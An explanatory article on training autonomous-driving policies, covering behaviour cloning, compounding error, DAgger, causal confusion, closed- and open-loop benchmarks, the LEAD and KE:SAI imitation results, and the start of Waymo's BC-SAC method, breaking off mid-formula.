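# Combining reinforcement learning with expert demonstrations in driving policies

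## How a car learns from demonstrations and from rewards

A self-driving car's driving policy is the rule that turns sensor data into a path to follow or into commands for the steering, throttle and brake. Engineers long built the policy as the last stage of a chain, in which one module found the other vehicles, another predicted their movements, and a planner worked from the results. An end-to-end policy is instead a neural network that takes raw sensor data, such as camera images, and outputs the path or the commands. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui et al., 2026) traces the idea to ALVINN, a road-following network of the late 1980s, and to NVIDIA's later DAVE-2. Both showed that a network could replace hand-written driving rules, but they struggled with rare situations and unfamiliar surroundings.

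Such a network can learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of driving by an expert, usually a human but sometimes another program. Training a policy to reproduce demonstrations is called imitation learning. The network can also learn from a reward, a number that scores the driving, for example by adding points for progress and subtracting them for a collision. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, receives rewards, and gradually becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to higher ones.

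### The two objectives

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. Engineers cut the recordings into $N$ pairs, each holding an observation $o_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the expert took at that moment. A training program then looks for the network that best predicts the action from the observation:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_i),\,a_i\big)$$

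Here $\pi_\theta$ is the driving policy, $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the network, and $\pi_\theta(o_i)$ is the action the policy outputs for observation $o_i$. The loss $\ell$ measures how far this output is from the expert's action; for a steering angle, it might be the squared difference. The action can also be a path for the next few seconds, in which case the loss compares points along the policy's path and the expert's. This is ordinary supervised learning, as used to train networks to label photographs.

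Reinforcement learning needs somewhere for the policy to act, which in practice nearly always means a simulator. Zhu and Zhao (2021), in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, give the standard objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\Big]$$

The symbol $\tau$ stands for the sequence of situations and actions in one drive, during which the policy $\pi_\theta$ controls the car for $T$ decisions. The reward after decision $t$ is $r_t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away keeps about 37% of its weight. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over many drives, since traffic varies and the policy may choose actions partly at random. In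 the most basic training method, the program isn't given the correct action for any moment. It runs the policy, adds up the discounted reward that followed each action, and adjusts $\theta$ so that actions with a high total become more probable.

The formulas look alike, but behaviour cloning averages over situations that the expert reached, while reinforcement learning averages over those that the policy itself reaches, including bad ones.

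### How a small error grows

In this example with invented numbers, a cloned policy is driving down the middle of a lane at ten metres a second (36 km/h). A slight steering error leaves the car pointing one degree to the right of the lane's direction, and a second later it is 17 centimetres off centre. The lane markings have shifted slightly in the camera image, and the recordings hold few images like this one because the expert kept to the middle. The network's prediction gets worse, and the policy lets the angle grow to three degrees where an expert would steer gently back. The car now drifts by half a metre a second. Two seconds later it is more than a metre to the right, with its wheels over the line and a kerb in the corner of the image. No demonstration began from there, so the network's output is close to a guess.

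In statistics, covariate shift is a difference between the inputs in training and those in use. In the example, the policy's own actions caused it. Compounding error is the process in which small mistakes lead to less familiar situations and so to larger mistakes. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of lane drift to explain why a policy that matches recordings closely can still leave the road.

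Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a ceiling on the damage. Let each decision carry a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (a complete failure), and write $J(\pi)$ for the total cost that policy $\pi$ can expect over $T$ decisions. The expert's policy is $\pi^*$. If the cloned policy picks a different action from the expert with probability $\epsilon$ per decision, measured on the situations in which the expert finds itself, then

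$$J(\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

The square arises because the policy has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, each with probability $\epsilon$, and a mistake can affect every later decision. In the worst case, the policy never recovers and incurs the maximum penalty at each remaining decision, of which there may be nearly $T$.

A remedy followed within the year. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It starts from a cloned policy and lets that policy drive. The expert then goes through the situations the policy reached and labels each one with the action an expert would have taken there. These new pairs join the old dataset, the policy trains again on everything, and the cycle repeats. After a few rounds the data include the off-centre views,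 with the correct way out of each. For a policy with error rate $\epsilon$ on the situations that it reaches itself, the ceiling becomes

$$J(\pi)\ \le\ J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\epsilon$$

The recovery constant $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small when a good driver could quickly undo the error, such as a drift of 17 centimetres. If the car has pulled out in front of a lorry, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and then the linear ceiling is no better than the quadratic one.

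A car that plans ten times a second makes 600 decisions in a minute. If it errs with probability 0.0001 at each decision, the quadratic ceiling on extra cost is 600² × 0.0001 = 36, equivalent to 3.6 seconds of complete failure in every minute. With $u$ equal to 1, the linear ceiling is 600 × 0.0001 = 0.06. Faster decisions widen the gap between the two ceilings. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) runs a small cloned network at 20 decisions a second in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. At the same error rate, the ceilings for a minute of 1,200 decisions would be 144 and 0.12.

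Both figures are worst cases. Behaviour cloning can do as badly as the quadratic formula allows in an artificial problem with only three states, but it often does better on a real road, because a slightly off-centre view still resembles a centred one. The comparison also slightly favours DAgger. DAgger's error rate is measured in the messier situations that the learner reaches, where 0.0001 is harder to achieve, and its full guarantee includes an extra constant that does not grow with $T$.

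The effect also appears in experiments. Ross and colleagues trained a simple steering controller for a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. Training on more laps by the human expert did not reduce the falls, because the laps were all similar and never included a kart near the edge. DAgger, with one lap of new data per round, almost eliminated the falls after five rounds and eliminated them after fifteen.

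Labelling is the hard part on a real road. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, point out that a human who must say how to steer a car without controlling it responds late and then over-corrects. They instead let the human supervise and take over only when necessary. The learner treats the moments without a takeover as good enough and the moments just before one as bad. In a driving task, it learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control.

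### What later theory changed

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the usual reading of these bounds for more than a decade had been too simple. That reading was that plain cloning scales badly with the length of the task and that interaction with the expert fixes this. They replaced the count of wrong actions with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more heavily the lower the probability it assigned to the expert's action, and they analysed whole drives instead of single decisions. The learner's drive and the expert's are identical until the first disagreement, so the chance that the two ever disagree is the same whichever of them is in control, and the expert's recordings are enough to estimate it.

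For a fixed number of demonstrations, the resulting bound on the learner's shortfall grows linearly with the number of decisions, or not at all if the total reward has a fixed range. Foster and colleagues also proved that no interactive method, including DAgger, can improve on this bound in general without further assumptions. The bound depends on three conditions. First, the network must use the same parameters at every time step, as driving networks do. Second, the expert must always act the same way in the same situation. Human drivers don't, and for experts who vary, the quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are recoverable. Third, some setting of the network's parameters must reproduce the expert exactly, which is doubtful when the expert knows things that the car's cameras cannot show.

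Continuous actions cause a different problem. A steering angle can take any value in a range, so a learner will almost never match the expert's exactly, and the distances that Foster and colleagues rely on cannot become small. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a policy's error when it is run can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This holds even when the expert is smooth and predictable and disturbances to the system die out on their own. Their proof uses two systems that cannot be distinguished from the demonstrations, and any smooth, deterministic policy that copies the expert well will destabilise one of them. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control at all eventually produced smaller errors than every learned policy.

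This is also a worst case, on a system that the researchers designed to be hard, and they found three ways to avoid it. A policy can commit to a short sequence of actions at a time (an "action chunk"). It can draw its actions from a richer probability distribution, as diffusion policies do by refining random noise into an action. Or the expert's data can cover a wide enough range of situations around the normal path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) adds guarantees for chunking in stable systems, and for adding noise while the expert drives so that the recordings include small deviations and the expert's corrections. Many driving policies already output several seconds of path at once, but the car usually replans long before it reaches the end of that path, so the protection is probably partial.

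### New errors and new places

The drifting car met unfamiliar views because its own earlier actions had led it to them. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) attributes several classic failures of imitation to this feedback. It shows how to correct for the feedback when the expert's data gives at least some coverage to the situations the learner reaches and it is possible to recover from an error in a single step. The paper acknowledges that single-step recovery is often a very strong requirement.

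A car can also meet unfamiliar views even if its policy has made no mistake, for example because it is in another country or it has started to snow. Researchers often use "distribution shift" both for this and for unfamiliar views caused by the policy's own mistakes, but the two problems need different remedies.

A simulator deals well with distribution shift caused by the policy's own errors, because the policy produces the missing data by driving. When the car drifts, an expert can label the resulting view or a reward can score what happens next. As training changes the policy's mistakes, the examples change too, and no one gets hurt. But the policy gets no practice with conditions the simulator leaves out, such as snow or trams. Reinforcement learning improves the expected reward in the world where training takes place, and better recovery skills may or may not carry over to another. The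 simulator can also add a shift of its own, since its images and traffic differ from real ones. Xu and colleagues list that discrepancy among the main limits on how well trained policies generalise.

Test data described as "unseen" can still come from routes the policy was trained on. Kieto trained on the first 70% of each recording, separately for left turns, right turns and straight driving, and validated on the remaining 30%. The policy predicted steering with an average error of 0.013 on a scale from −1 to 1. The validation data came from new moments on the same routes, and Kieto explicitly declines to treat the result as evidence of driving ability. Held-out routes, towns and weather each test a further kind of generalization.

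### What demonstrations and rewards leave out

Demonstrations from good drivers teach a car little about recovery, because good drivers rarely need to recover. In Kieto's training data, which came from CARLA's built-in autopilot, 89% of the short windows show straight driving and only 2% show any braking, even though the collection program balanced left turns, right turns and straight runs. Human recordings are similar. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark built on recorded city driving and tested a dummy planner that just holds its speed and direction. On ordinary recordings, the dummy scored 79%, against 91% for the human drivers. With the trivial scenes filtered out, it scored 22%. Near-crashes are even rarer, and staging them in traffic would be unethical.

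The imitation loss also doesn't measure the consequences of an error. It gives a thirty-centimetre error the same score whether the car moves towards an empty shoulder or an oncoming lorry. Yang and colleagues give the example of two paths that lie equally far from the expert's, where one is smooth and the other brakes and accelerates hard for no reason. A cloned network may also learn the right action from the wrong cue, which researchers call shortcut learning.

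A reward can directly score the consequences of a car's actions, but someone has to design it. If the penalty for a collision is too heavy, the best policy may be to stay parked, and if it is too light, the car forces its way through traffic. Zhu and Zhao reviewed published designs and found that researchers choose rewards mostly by trial and error, and that changing the design or its parameters can produce substantially different driving. Yang and colleagues add that the total reward can rise because the policy exploits one easy component, while overall driving does not improve.

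Exploration, the search for actions worth rewarding, is also difficult. An untrained network that steers at random will leave the road within seconds and take a very long time to happen to make a clean left turn across traffic. Exploration remains a problem later in training. Several recent methods let the policy attempt the same scene many times and reinforce the attempts that score above the group's average, but on a quiet street every attempt scores about the same, so there is almost nothing to reinforce.

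Demonstrations and rewards each make up for part of what the other lacks. Demonstrations show a learner which situations competent drivers are usually in, which greatly shortens its search for a good driving policy. Rewards can provide feedback in situations that no demonstration covers.

### Four ways to combine them

The most common recipe is to start from imitation. Engineers clone a policy first and then continue with reinforcement learning, so that exploration begins from competent driving. To stop the policy from forgetting what it copied, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the cloned version:

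$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\big]-\lambda\,\Omega(\theta)$$

$R(\tau)$ is the total reward for a drive, $\Omega(\theta)$ measures how far the new policy has departed from the cloned one, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that departure is penalised. The policy barely improves if $\lambda$ is high, but if it is low, the policy may drift into driving that scores well and looks nothing like a human's. Yang and colleagues add that a cloned policy tends to stay near its demonstrations, and that reinforcement learning cannot strengthen a manoeuvre the policy never tries.

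Engineers can instead add the two losses and train on both at the same time, as Waymo did with BC-SAC. The demonstrations then stay in use throughout training, which makes forgetting less likely. But engineers have to choose how to weight imitation against reward, and the two can conflict when the human in the recording drove badly.

A third approach uses rewards to choose among imitated plans. The cloned policy proposes a set of candidate paths for the current observation, a scoring function estimates how well each would turn out, and the car follows the highest-scoring one. The policy need not change. This keeps the car close to human-like behaviour, but it works only if the candidates include a good path, because the scorer can only choose among them.

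The last approach reverses the usual order by using a policy trained on rewards to supply the demonstrations. Engineers train this privileged policy, the teacher, by reinforcement learning in a simulator, giving it exact positions, maps and signals that a car on the road would have to infer. It learns faster because it doesn't have to interpret images. In a step called distillation, a second policy, the student, learns to copy the teacher using only sensor data. DAgger becomes practical here because a program can label every situation the student reaches without the delay and fatigue of a human expert. The student can't copy reactions that depend on information only the teacher receives, such as the position of a cyclist hidden behind a van.

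### How researchers test a driving policy

In an open-loop test, researchers give the policy recorded observations and compare its output with what the expert did, typically by measuring the average distance between the two paths. The next observation comes from the recording regardless of what the policy decided. The test is easy to run and repeatable, but the drifting car would pass it, because after each slight error the next recorded observation shows the car back in the middle of the lane.

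In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions determine what it observes next, so errors can accumulate. Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator, has 220 short routes. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor for each offence, such as 0.60 for hitting a vehicle or 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but commits both offences once scores 42 out of 100.

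In a closed-loop simulation, the policy's actions change what it sees next, but the simulation also needs a way to determine what other road users do. Under log replay, they repeat their recorded movements no matter how the policy drives. If the policy brakes where the human driver did not, the car behind may hit it. A driver who gave way in the recording will give way again, even if the policy did nothing to prompt it. Reactive traffic responds to the policy, often using a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets each car's speed according to the gap to the car ahead and that car's speed. This removes the unrealistic rear-end crashes, but cars that all follow one rule along the centre of their lanes are still a poor substitute for human drivers.

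Between the open and closed loop lies NAVSIM. In the first version the policy receives one real observation and plans four seconds of driving. A simulator moves the car along that plan while the other road users follow the log, and the policy gets no second look. The score for each scene is

$$\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC falls to 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, or to 0.5 if it causes one with a static object. DAC falls to 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. EP measures progress, TTC measures whether the car always stays at least a set time away from a collision, and C measures comfort. A safe, smooth plan that makes 60% of the possible progress scores 0.83, while a plan that causes a crash with a cyclist scores 0. Yang and colleagues still class this version as open-loop because the policy never has to respond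 to the results of its own plan.

The second version comes closer to a closed loop. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) rendered extra camera views in advance for positions around the point the human driver reached after four seconds, including some up to two metres to either side. The policy plans again from each of these positions. Views near where its first plan would have taken the car count most, and the final score multiplies the results of the two stages. The test therefore measures whether the policy can recover from an error like its own, without a simulator having to render images as it drives. Most other vehicles also react to the traffic around them, while pedestrians still follow the log. This kind of test is usually called "pseudo-closed-loop".

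In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used published results to check how well simpler tests predict the score on Bench2Drive, the full driving test. They found no significant relation between distance from the expert's path and the Bench2Drive score. Among their seven methods, UniAD had the smallest distance and the second-worst driving score. The score from NAVSIM's first version was a much better predictor. Across eight methods, its ranking correlated with the Bench2Drive ranking at 0.90, where 1 would mean identical order, though SafeDrive fell from third place on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute that drop to penalties for slow driving, but the cause is uncertain because the Bench2Drive protocol they used for this comparison leaves speed out of the driving score.

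Cao and colleagues ran a larger comparison of 83 planners in a reactive simulator. Their two-stage score accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, compared with 70% for a single-stage score. All 83 planners were privileged, meaning they were given exact positions and maps, so the comparison leaves out the mistakes a policy makes when it has to interpret camera images.

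## Imitation alone: what the policy copies and where it fails

In 2019, the usual benchmark in the CARLA simulator counted a drive as a success if the car reached its destination, even if it hit something on the way. Cloned policies did well on this benchmark. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) introduced a stricter test called NoCrash, and the failures found with it still appear in much later policies.

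### The NoCrash test

NoCrash ends a drive as a failure at the first collision above a set force. It has 25 routes, which the car drives on empty roads, in regular traffic and in dense traffic. The car drives the full set in the training town and in a town the policy has never seen, with familiar weather and two held-out kinds of weather in each.

The demonstrations came from a privileged program that drove at about 35 km/h on straight roads and 15 km/h in turns, and never changed lane or overtook. Codevilla and colleagues kept 100 hours of its driving, all from one town with 2.9 km of road, and trained most of their policies on 10 of those hours. To guard against compounding error, they nudged the program's steering off course part of the time and kept its corrections, but not the nudges, as training examples.

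The paper's best policy, CILRS, received one camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left at the next junction", and output steering, throttle and brake. The table gives the percentage of routes it completed.

| Traffic | Training town and weather | New weather only | New town only | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 97 | 96 | 66 | 90 |
| Regular | 83 | 77 | 49 | 56 |
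| Dense | 42 | 47 | 23 | 24 |

Traffic reduced performance more than unfamiliar surroundings did. Going from empty roads to dense traffic lowered performance by 55 points in the training town, while changing both the town and the weather lowered it by 7 points on empty roads. In dense traffic in the new town and weather, 37% of drives ended with the car hitting another vehicle. The steering corrections in the training data could do little to prevent these collisions, since they taught the policy how to return to its lane but not how to respond to the car in front.

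On empty roads, the new town was much harder under familiar weather (66% success) than under new weather (90%), even though new weather should have made the test harder. Codevilla and colleagues note that earlier work found the same oddity. Whatever the cause, the number of things that differ from training is a poor guide to how difficult a test will be.

The success rate also doesn't account for red-light violations, because running a red light doesn't end a drive. On empty roads, CILRS crossed 47% of the lights on red in the training conditions and 64% in the new town and weather.

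Even so, CILRS was well ahead of its rivals, including CIRL, a 2018 method that combined imitation with reinforcement learning. On the older benchmark, with traffic and in the new town and weather, CILRS completed 90% of drives and CIRL completed 62%. The comparison is loose, since the two used different networks and data, and the CILRS figure comes from the best of five training runs. But a better network and better demonstrations evidently helped more at that point than adding a reward.

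The random seed used in training also affected performance. Codevilla and colleagues trained CILRS twelve times, changing only the seed, and estimated that the success rate in dense traffic could vary by as much as 42%. Starting from a network already trained to classify photographs cut the variation on empty roads from 23% to 4%, but in dense traffic only from 42% to 38%. Of two policies that differed only in seed, one tended to rear-end other cars and the other kept stopping when there was no danger. A difference of a few percentage points between two methods, each trained once, may therefore be due to the seed rather than the method.

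### Why the car does not restart

Adding demonstrations does not always improve an imitation policy. Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of demonstrations, and 10 hours gave the best result in most conditions. On empty roads in the new town and weather, the policy trained on 100 hours completed 55% of its drives, against 91% for the one trained on 10. The drop came from drives that ran out of time, not from collisions. Timeouts, which include drives where the car stopped and stayed stopped, rose from 4% to 42%.

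A policy trained only by imitation can stop and then fail to start again. This is called the inertia problem, and it comes from the recordings used for training. If the expert waits 30 seconds at a red light, a recording at ten frames a second contains 300 frames in which the speed is zero and the throttle is off. When the light changes, the speed is still zero for only a frame or two while the expert presses the throttle. A network can get nearly all of these frames right with the rule "if the speed is zero, do not accelerate", without finding the traffic light in the image.

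In the simulator, the policy then stops the car somewhere the expert never stopped, perhaps at a shadow across the road. Once the speed is zero, the rule gives no throttle, which keeps the speed at zero in the next frame. The car can stand there until time runs out, even if nothing in the scene requires it to stop.

Another 90 hours of data from the same town add waiting frames about as fast as they add departures, so the false rule stays as accurate as before. Codevilla and colleagues argue more generally that common situations in driving data pile up faster than varied ones. They saw a milder form of this problem when the policy reacted better to cars whose model and colour were more common in the data.

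To fix this, they also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image. This requires it to pick out visual cues such as free space ahead, bends and traffic lights, which the planner can use instead of the speed reading. In the new town and weather, the change raised success from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. It made almost no difference in regular traffic, and some cars still failed to restart.

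### Copying the car's own speed

A similar failure can occur when the car is moving. Suppose an expert is following a van at a steady 10 metres a second when the van slows down, and the expert brakes for four seconds, or forty frames. If the policy's inputs show how its speed has been changing, it can match the expert on almost every frame by continuing whatever the car was doing. It is wrong only around the moment when the expert starts to brake. When the policy drives, that moment matters most, because no expert is there to start the braking.

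*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) defines the copycat problem for policies that receive several recent observations. The network can work out the previous action from these observations and repeat it. Researchers often call the same fault "inertia".

The usual measure of error, the average distance from the expert's position at each moment, encourages the shortcut. A path that is 10% too fast at 10 metres a second ends up 4 metres ahead of the expert after four seconds, for an average error of 2 metres. A path that drifts steadily to the right and ends up 2 metres off, perhaps over the kerb, has an average error of only 1 metre. *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), from KE:SAI, a research organisation that publishes open driving policies, includes an interactive example in which a harmless change of speed can count as a larger error than swerving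 off the road. A network trained to reduce this error gains a lot from predicting speed well, and the easiest way to do that is to rely on the current speed.

Giving a policy more information can make it drive worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) describes this effect and illustrates it with a camera that can see the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these images learns to brake when the light is on, and its predictions on the recordings are excellent. On the road, the light never comes on because the policy doesn't brake until the light is on. With the dashboard covered, the same network has to rely on the view of the road, and it drives better.

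The imitation loss does not distinguish between the two networks, because it falls whenever an input helps predict the expert's action, whether that input caused the action or resulted from it. The brake light and speed reflect the expert's decisions in the recordings but the policy's own decisions when it drives. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical symptom as a low open-loop loss followed by poor closed-loop driving.

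Covering the dashboard is easy, but a driving policy needs to know its speed. Codevilla and colleagues note that without this input, it could not learn when to accelerate or brake to reach the right speed. More general remedies try to identify the false cues and hide only those. De Haan and colleagues trained policies for many possible sets of causes, then let them act to find out which set was right. By their own account, they had validated the method only in fairly simple synthetic settings. Instead of searching this way, Pfrommer and colleagues controlled the situation in which each demonstration starts. They tested the idea on balancing a pole and moving a simple arm, which, like de Haan and colleagues' settings, are far simpler than driving in traffic.

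### Steering at the route

Many CARLA policies navigate by target points, which are map coordinates placed at intervals along the planned route. In the demonstrations the expert stays on the route, so its path over the next few seconds nearly always leads towards the next point. A network can therefore match most of the expert's steering by drawing a smooth line to that point and making little use of the camera image.

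In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) found that nearly all of the leading CARLA policies steer towards the target point, and concluded that this habit was critical to their progress. It helps because it hides covariate shift. When a cloned car drifts out of its lane, the target point is still on the route, so steering towards it brings the car back. Part of what looked like learned recovery came from following the target point.

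Steering towards the next point on the route fails when that point is badly placed. If the route calls for a lane change, the next point may lie in the adjacent lane. The expert would wait for a gap, but the policy turns towards the point at once, even if another vehicle is there. It also steers towards points that lie inside obstacles or off the road. On a roundabout the next point can be behind the car, and the policy may then fail to plan a coherent path. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) reports these failures in TransFuser v5, a strong policy, in clear weather and light traffic, so poor visibility did not cause them.

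Another weakness of TransFuser v5 was that it used the target point to choose its steering but not its speed. On the route, its steering and speed matched because the expert's always did. Once the car had left the route, it could turn hard towards the target point at a speed that wasn't chosen for that turn.

### An expert that is easier to copy

LEAD (Learner-Expert Asymmetry in Driving) focuses mainly on the expert. CARLA's expert programs have privileged information, so the expert may brake for a pedestrian outside the camera's view. The learner's image shows no reason to brake, so the learner may link the braking to something irrelevant in the image. The expert may also drive through a narrow gap because it knows the other cars' exact speeds. A learner that estimates those speeds from images will copy the thin margin and sometimes hit something.

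Nguyen and colleagues therefore rewrote a rule-based expert, PDM-Lite, so that it would act only on what the learner could perceive. The new expert ignores road users outside the camera view and traffic lights that are not visible from the car. It slows down at night and in heavy rain. It brakes when a visible hazard is close, without waiting for an exact forecast of a collision. When it turns across oncoming traffic, it treats the approaching cars as larger than they are.

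They then changed how the learner receives its route. In TransFuser v5, the target point entered at the very end of the network, through a small module with little capacity for anything else. In TransFuser v6, it enters alongside the camera features, and the learner gets the previous, current and next target points instead of one. The table shows the driving score, out of 100, across these changes. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 2 km, while Bench2Drive's routes are about 150 metres long. All of the test towns also appear in training.

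| Policy | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser v5, copying the old expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Same network, copying the new expert | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Target point enters earlier | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points | 42.1 | 89.3 |
| More varied data (73 hours instead of 40) and added radar | 62 | 95.2 |
| The new expert itself | 73 | 96.8 |

The second row is the most informative because the learner's score on the long routes rose by half, even though the network and the amount of data stayed the same and the new expert drove no better than the old one. The effect of going from one target point to three is less certain on Longest6, where the 1.4-point difference is within the spread between training runs, but it is clearer on Bench2Drive.

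Scores near 95 on Bench2Drive overstate how well the policy drives. An offence near the end of a 150-metre route lowers the score only slightly, because most of the route is already complete. The policy drove 87% of routes without any offence, compared with 97% for the expert. Weakening the influence of the target points also made the cars leave their route more often, because they no longer steered sharply back to it.

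TransFuser v6 scored far below the old expert on long routes, especially in a town left out of its training data. CARLA's Town13 test has 20 routes that average 12.4 km, each with about 100 staged traffic situations. Its score adjusts for distance, so a car gains nothing by stopping early. TransFuser v6 scored 4.0 without Town13 in its training data and 14.7 with it, while the old expert scored 58.5. TransFuser v5, also without training in the town, got further along the routes than v6 (50% against 40%) but scored only 2.1 because it committed far more offences.

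### Learning to drive in a day

All of the work above used a simulator, with a program as the expert. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) applies the same lessons to recordings of human drivers. KE:SAI, where Nguyen, Jaeger and Geiger also work, released the policy on 2 November 2026 with its code, training recipe and a log of more than 50 experiments, including failed ones. The network has 68 million parameters and trains in less than a day on one machine with eight H100 processors.

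The policy is trained on about 1,800 hours of public data. About 1,650 hours come from the Physical AI AV dataset, 124 from nuPlan, and about 7 from the training scenes of AlpaSim, a simulator that renders realistic camera views of real streets. The policy receives the current front-camera image, another from one second earlier, and the car's speed. It can also take target points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead.

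Training has three stages, and their order is central to the method. In the first, the network learns only perception, marking out the scene as seen from above and drawing boxes around objects. It receives neither the speed nor a route. In the second stage, KE:SAI adds a planner that receives the speed and learns to copy the human drivers, still without target points. At a fork, it has to choose a branch from the scene alone. The last stage adds the target points and keeps the perception network frozen so that training can't discard its learned features in favor of this easier cue.

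Even then, training drops each of the three target points with a probability of 91%, so about 75% of examples (0.91³) have none. In those examples, the planner has to rely on perception. In the rest, the points can determine which branch it takes. With the same amount of computing, introducing target points later worked better than supplying them from the start.

Leaving out the route causes a problem at forks, where some human drivers went left and others right. A network trained to minimise its average distance from both paths will plan a path between them. KE:SAI therefore used a diffusion planner, which can learn both paths and then choose one. Averaging has sometimes been useful, though. Jaeger and colleagues found that earlier CARLA policies depended on it to slow down, because averaging "stop" and "go" produces a low speed.

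The second camera image is a more surprising choice, because a history of observations causes the copycat problem. KE:SAI lists it among the four most important elements of the recipe, along with the diffusion planner, the three stages and the removal of target points. A single image shows no motion, so without the earlier one, the planner's only information about how the scene is changing would be the car's own speed. The extra image probably does less harm here because the network learns perception before it starts imitating driving, but this is an inference from the design.

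The policy learned by imitating human driving, with no closed-loop practice and no tuning for any benchmark. With one set of weights, it performed about as well on each of six benchmarks as the best published policy trained the same way. In AlpaSim, it also scored above Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5, two much larger NVIDIA models. Alpamayo 1 learned from 80,000 hours of selected driving, more than forty times as much as this policy did.

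That result is little evidence of whether rewards help. NVIDIA's *alpamayo 1 5 10b*, the model card for the newer model, reports gains from reinforcement learning only in the quality of the model's written reasoning and in how well its actions match that reasoning. The models also differ in size, design and data, and the few hours from AlpaSim's own training scenes may have given the smaller policy an advantage in that simulator. The comparison does show that a huge stock of demonstrations can't make up for the lack of a careful training procedure, much as 100 hours from one town couldn't make up for a lack of variety in 2019.

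### How much of the failure comes from imitation

In the LEAD results, the original learner scored about 50 points below the expert on Longest6. Changes to the expert and the route input closed about 20 points of that gap, and more varied data and better sensors closed about 20 more, all without a reward. Much of the gap that researchers might have blamed on imitation therefore came from poor training.

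Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap of about 11 points to behaviour cloning itself, naming compounding errors and the inability to recover after leaving the route. They did not test that explanation, but they suggest DAgger or reinforcement learning as the next step. Some of the gap must also come from perception, because the expert still has exact positions for everything it reacts to. A fair test would train the same network on the same demonstrations with and without a reward.

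The results on Town13 give less support to the view that better training is enough. Even with the improved expert and inputs, leaving the town out of the training data cut the learner's score by almost three quarters. When the town was included, the learner still reached only a quarter of the old expert's score, so it also did poorly on long routes through familiar streets.

Unfamiliar objects also cause problems. In September 2026 Andreas Geiger presented Fail2Drive, a test that pairs CARLA routes with versions containing objects and situations absent from training. According to the summary in KE:SAI's *Talks*, several leading policies did much worse on the altered routes. They had memorised how to get round particular obstacles and ignored new ones. Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues go further in *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, writing that planners based on rules or imitation handle regular driving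 well but struggle in new scenarios. They were introducing a rival approach that uses no human demonstrations, and their cited evidence is LEAD, which tested imitation on a single unfamiliar town.

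## Adding a safety reward to imitation: Waymo's BC-SAC

The most direct way to measure what a reward adds is to train on the same recordings with and without one. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, came close to that comparison in *Imitation Is Not Enough*. They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco to train policies by imitation, by reward, and by both together. Their combined method, BC-SAC, adds behaviour cloning (BC) to a form of reinforcement learning called soft actor-critic (SAC).

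Waymo's perception system had already turned the sensor data into the positions of other road users and the state of the traffic lights. BC-SAC receives these instead of the raw sensor data, so it is not an end-to-end policy. It also receives a map and a route, and it outputs steering and acceleration. The recordings show where the car went but not what the driver did with the controls, so Lu and colleagues worked out, for each moment, which steering and acceleration would bring a simulated car closest to its next recorded position.

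### The actor and the critic

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) developed soft actor-critic on simulated control tasks in *Soft Actor-Critic*. The method trains two kinds of network. The actor is the policy. The critic, written $Q(s,a)$, estimates the total discounted reward that will follow if the car takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and the actor drives from then on.

After each simulated step, the training program knows the reward $r$ and the next situation $s'$. Leaving out a term for randomness, it moves the critic's estimate towards

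$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

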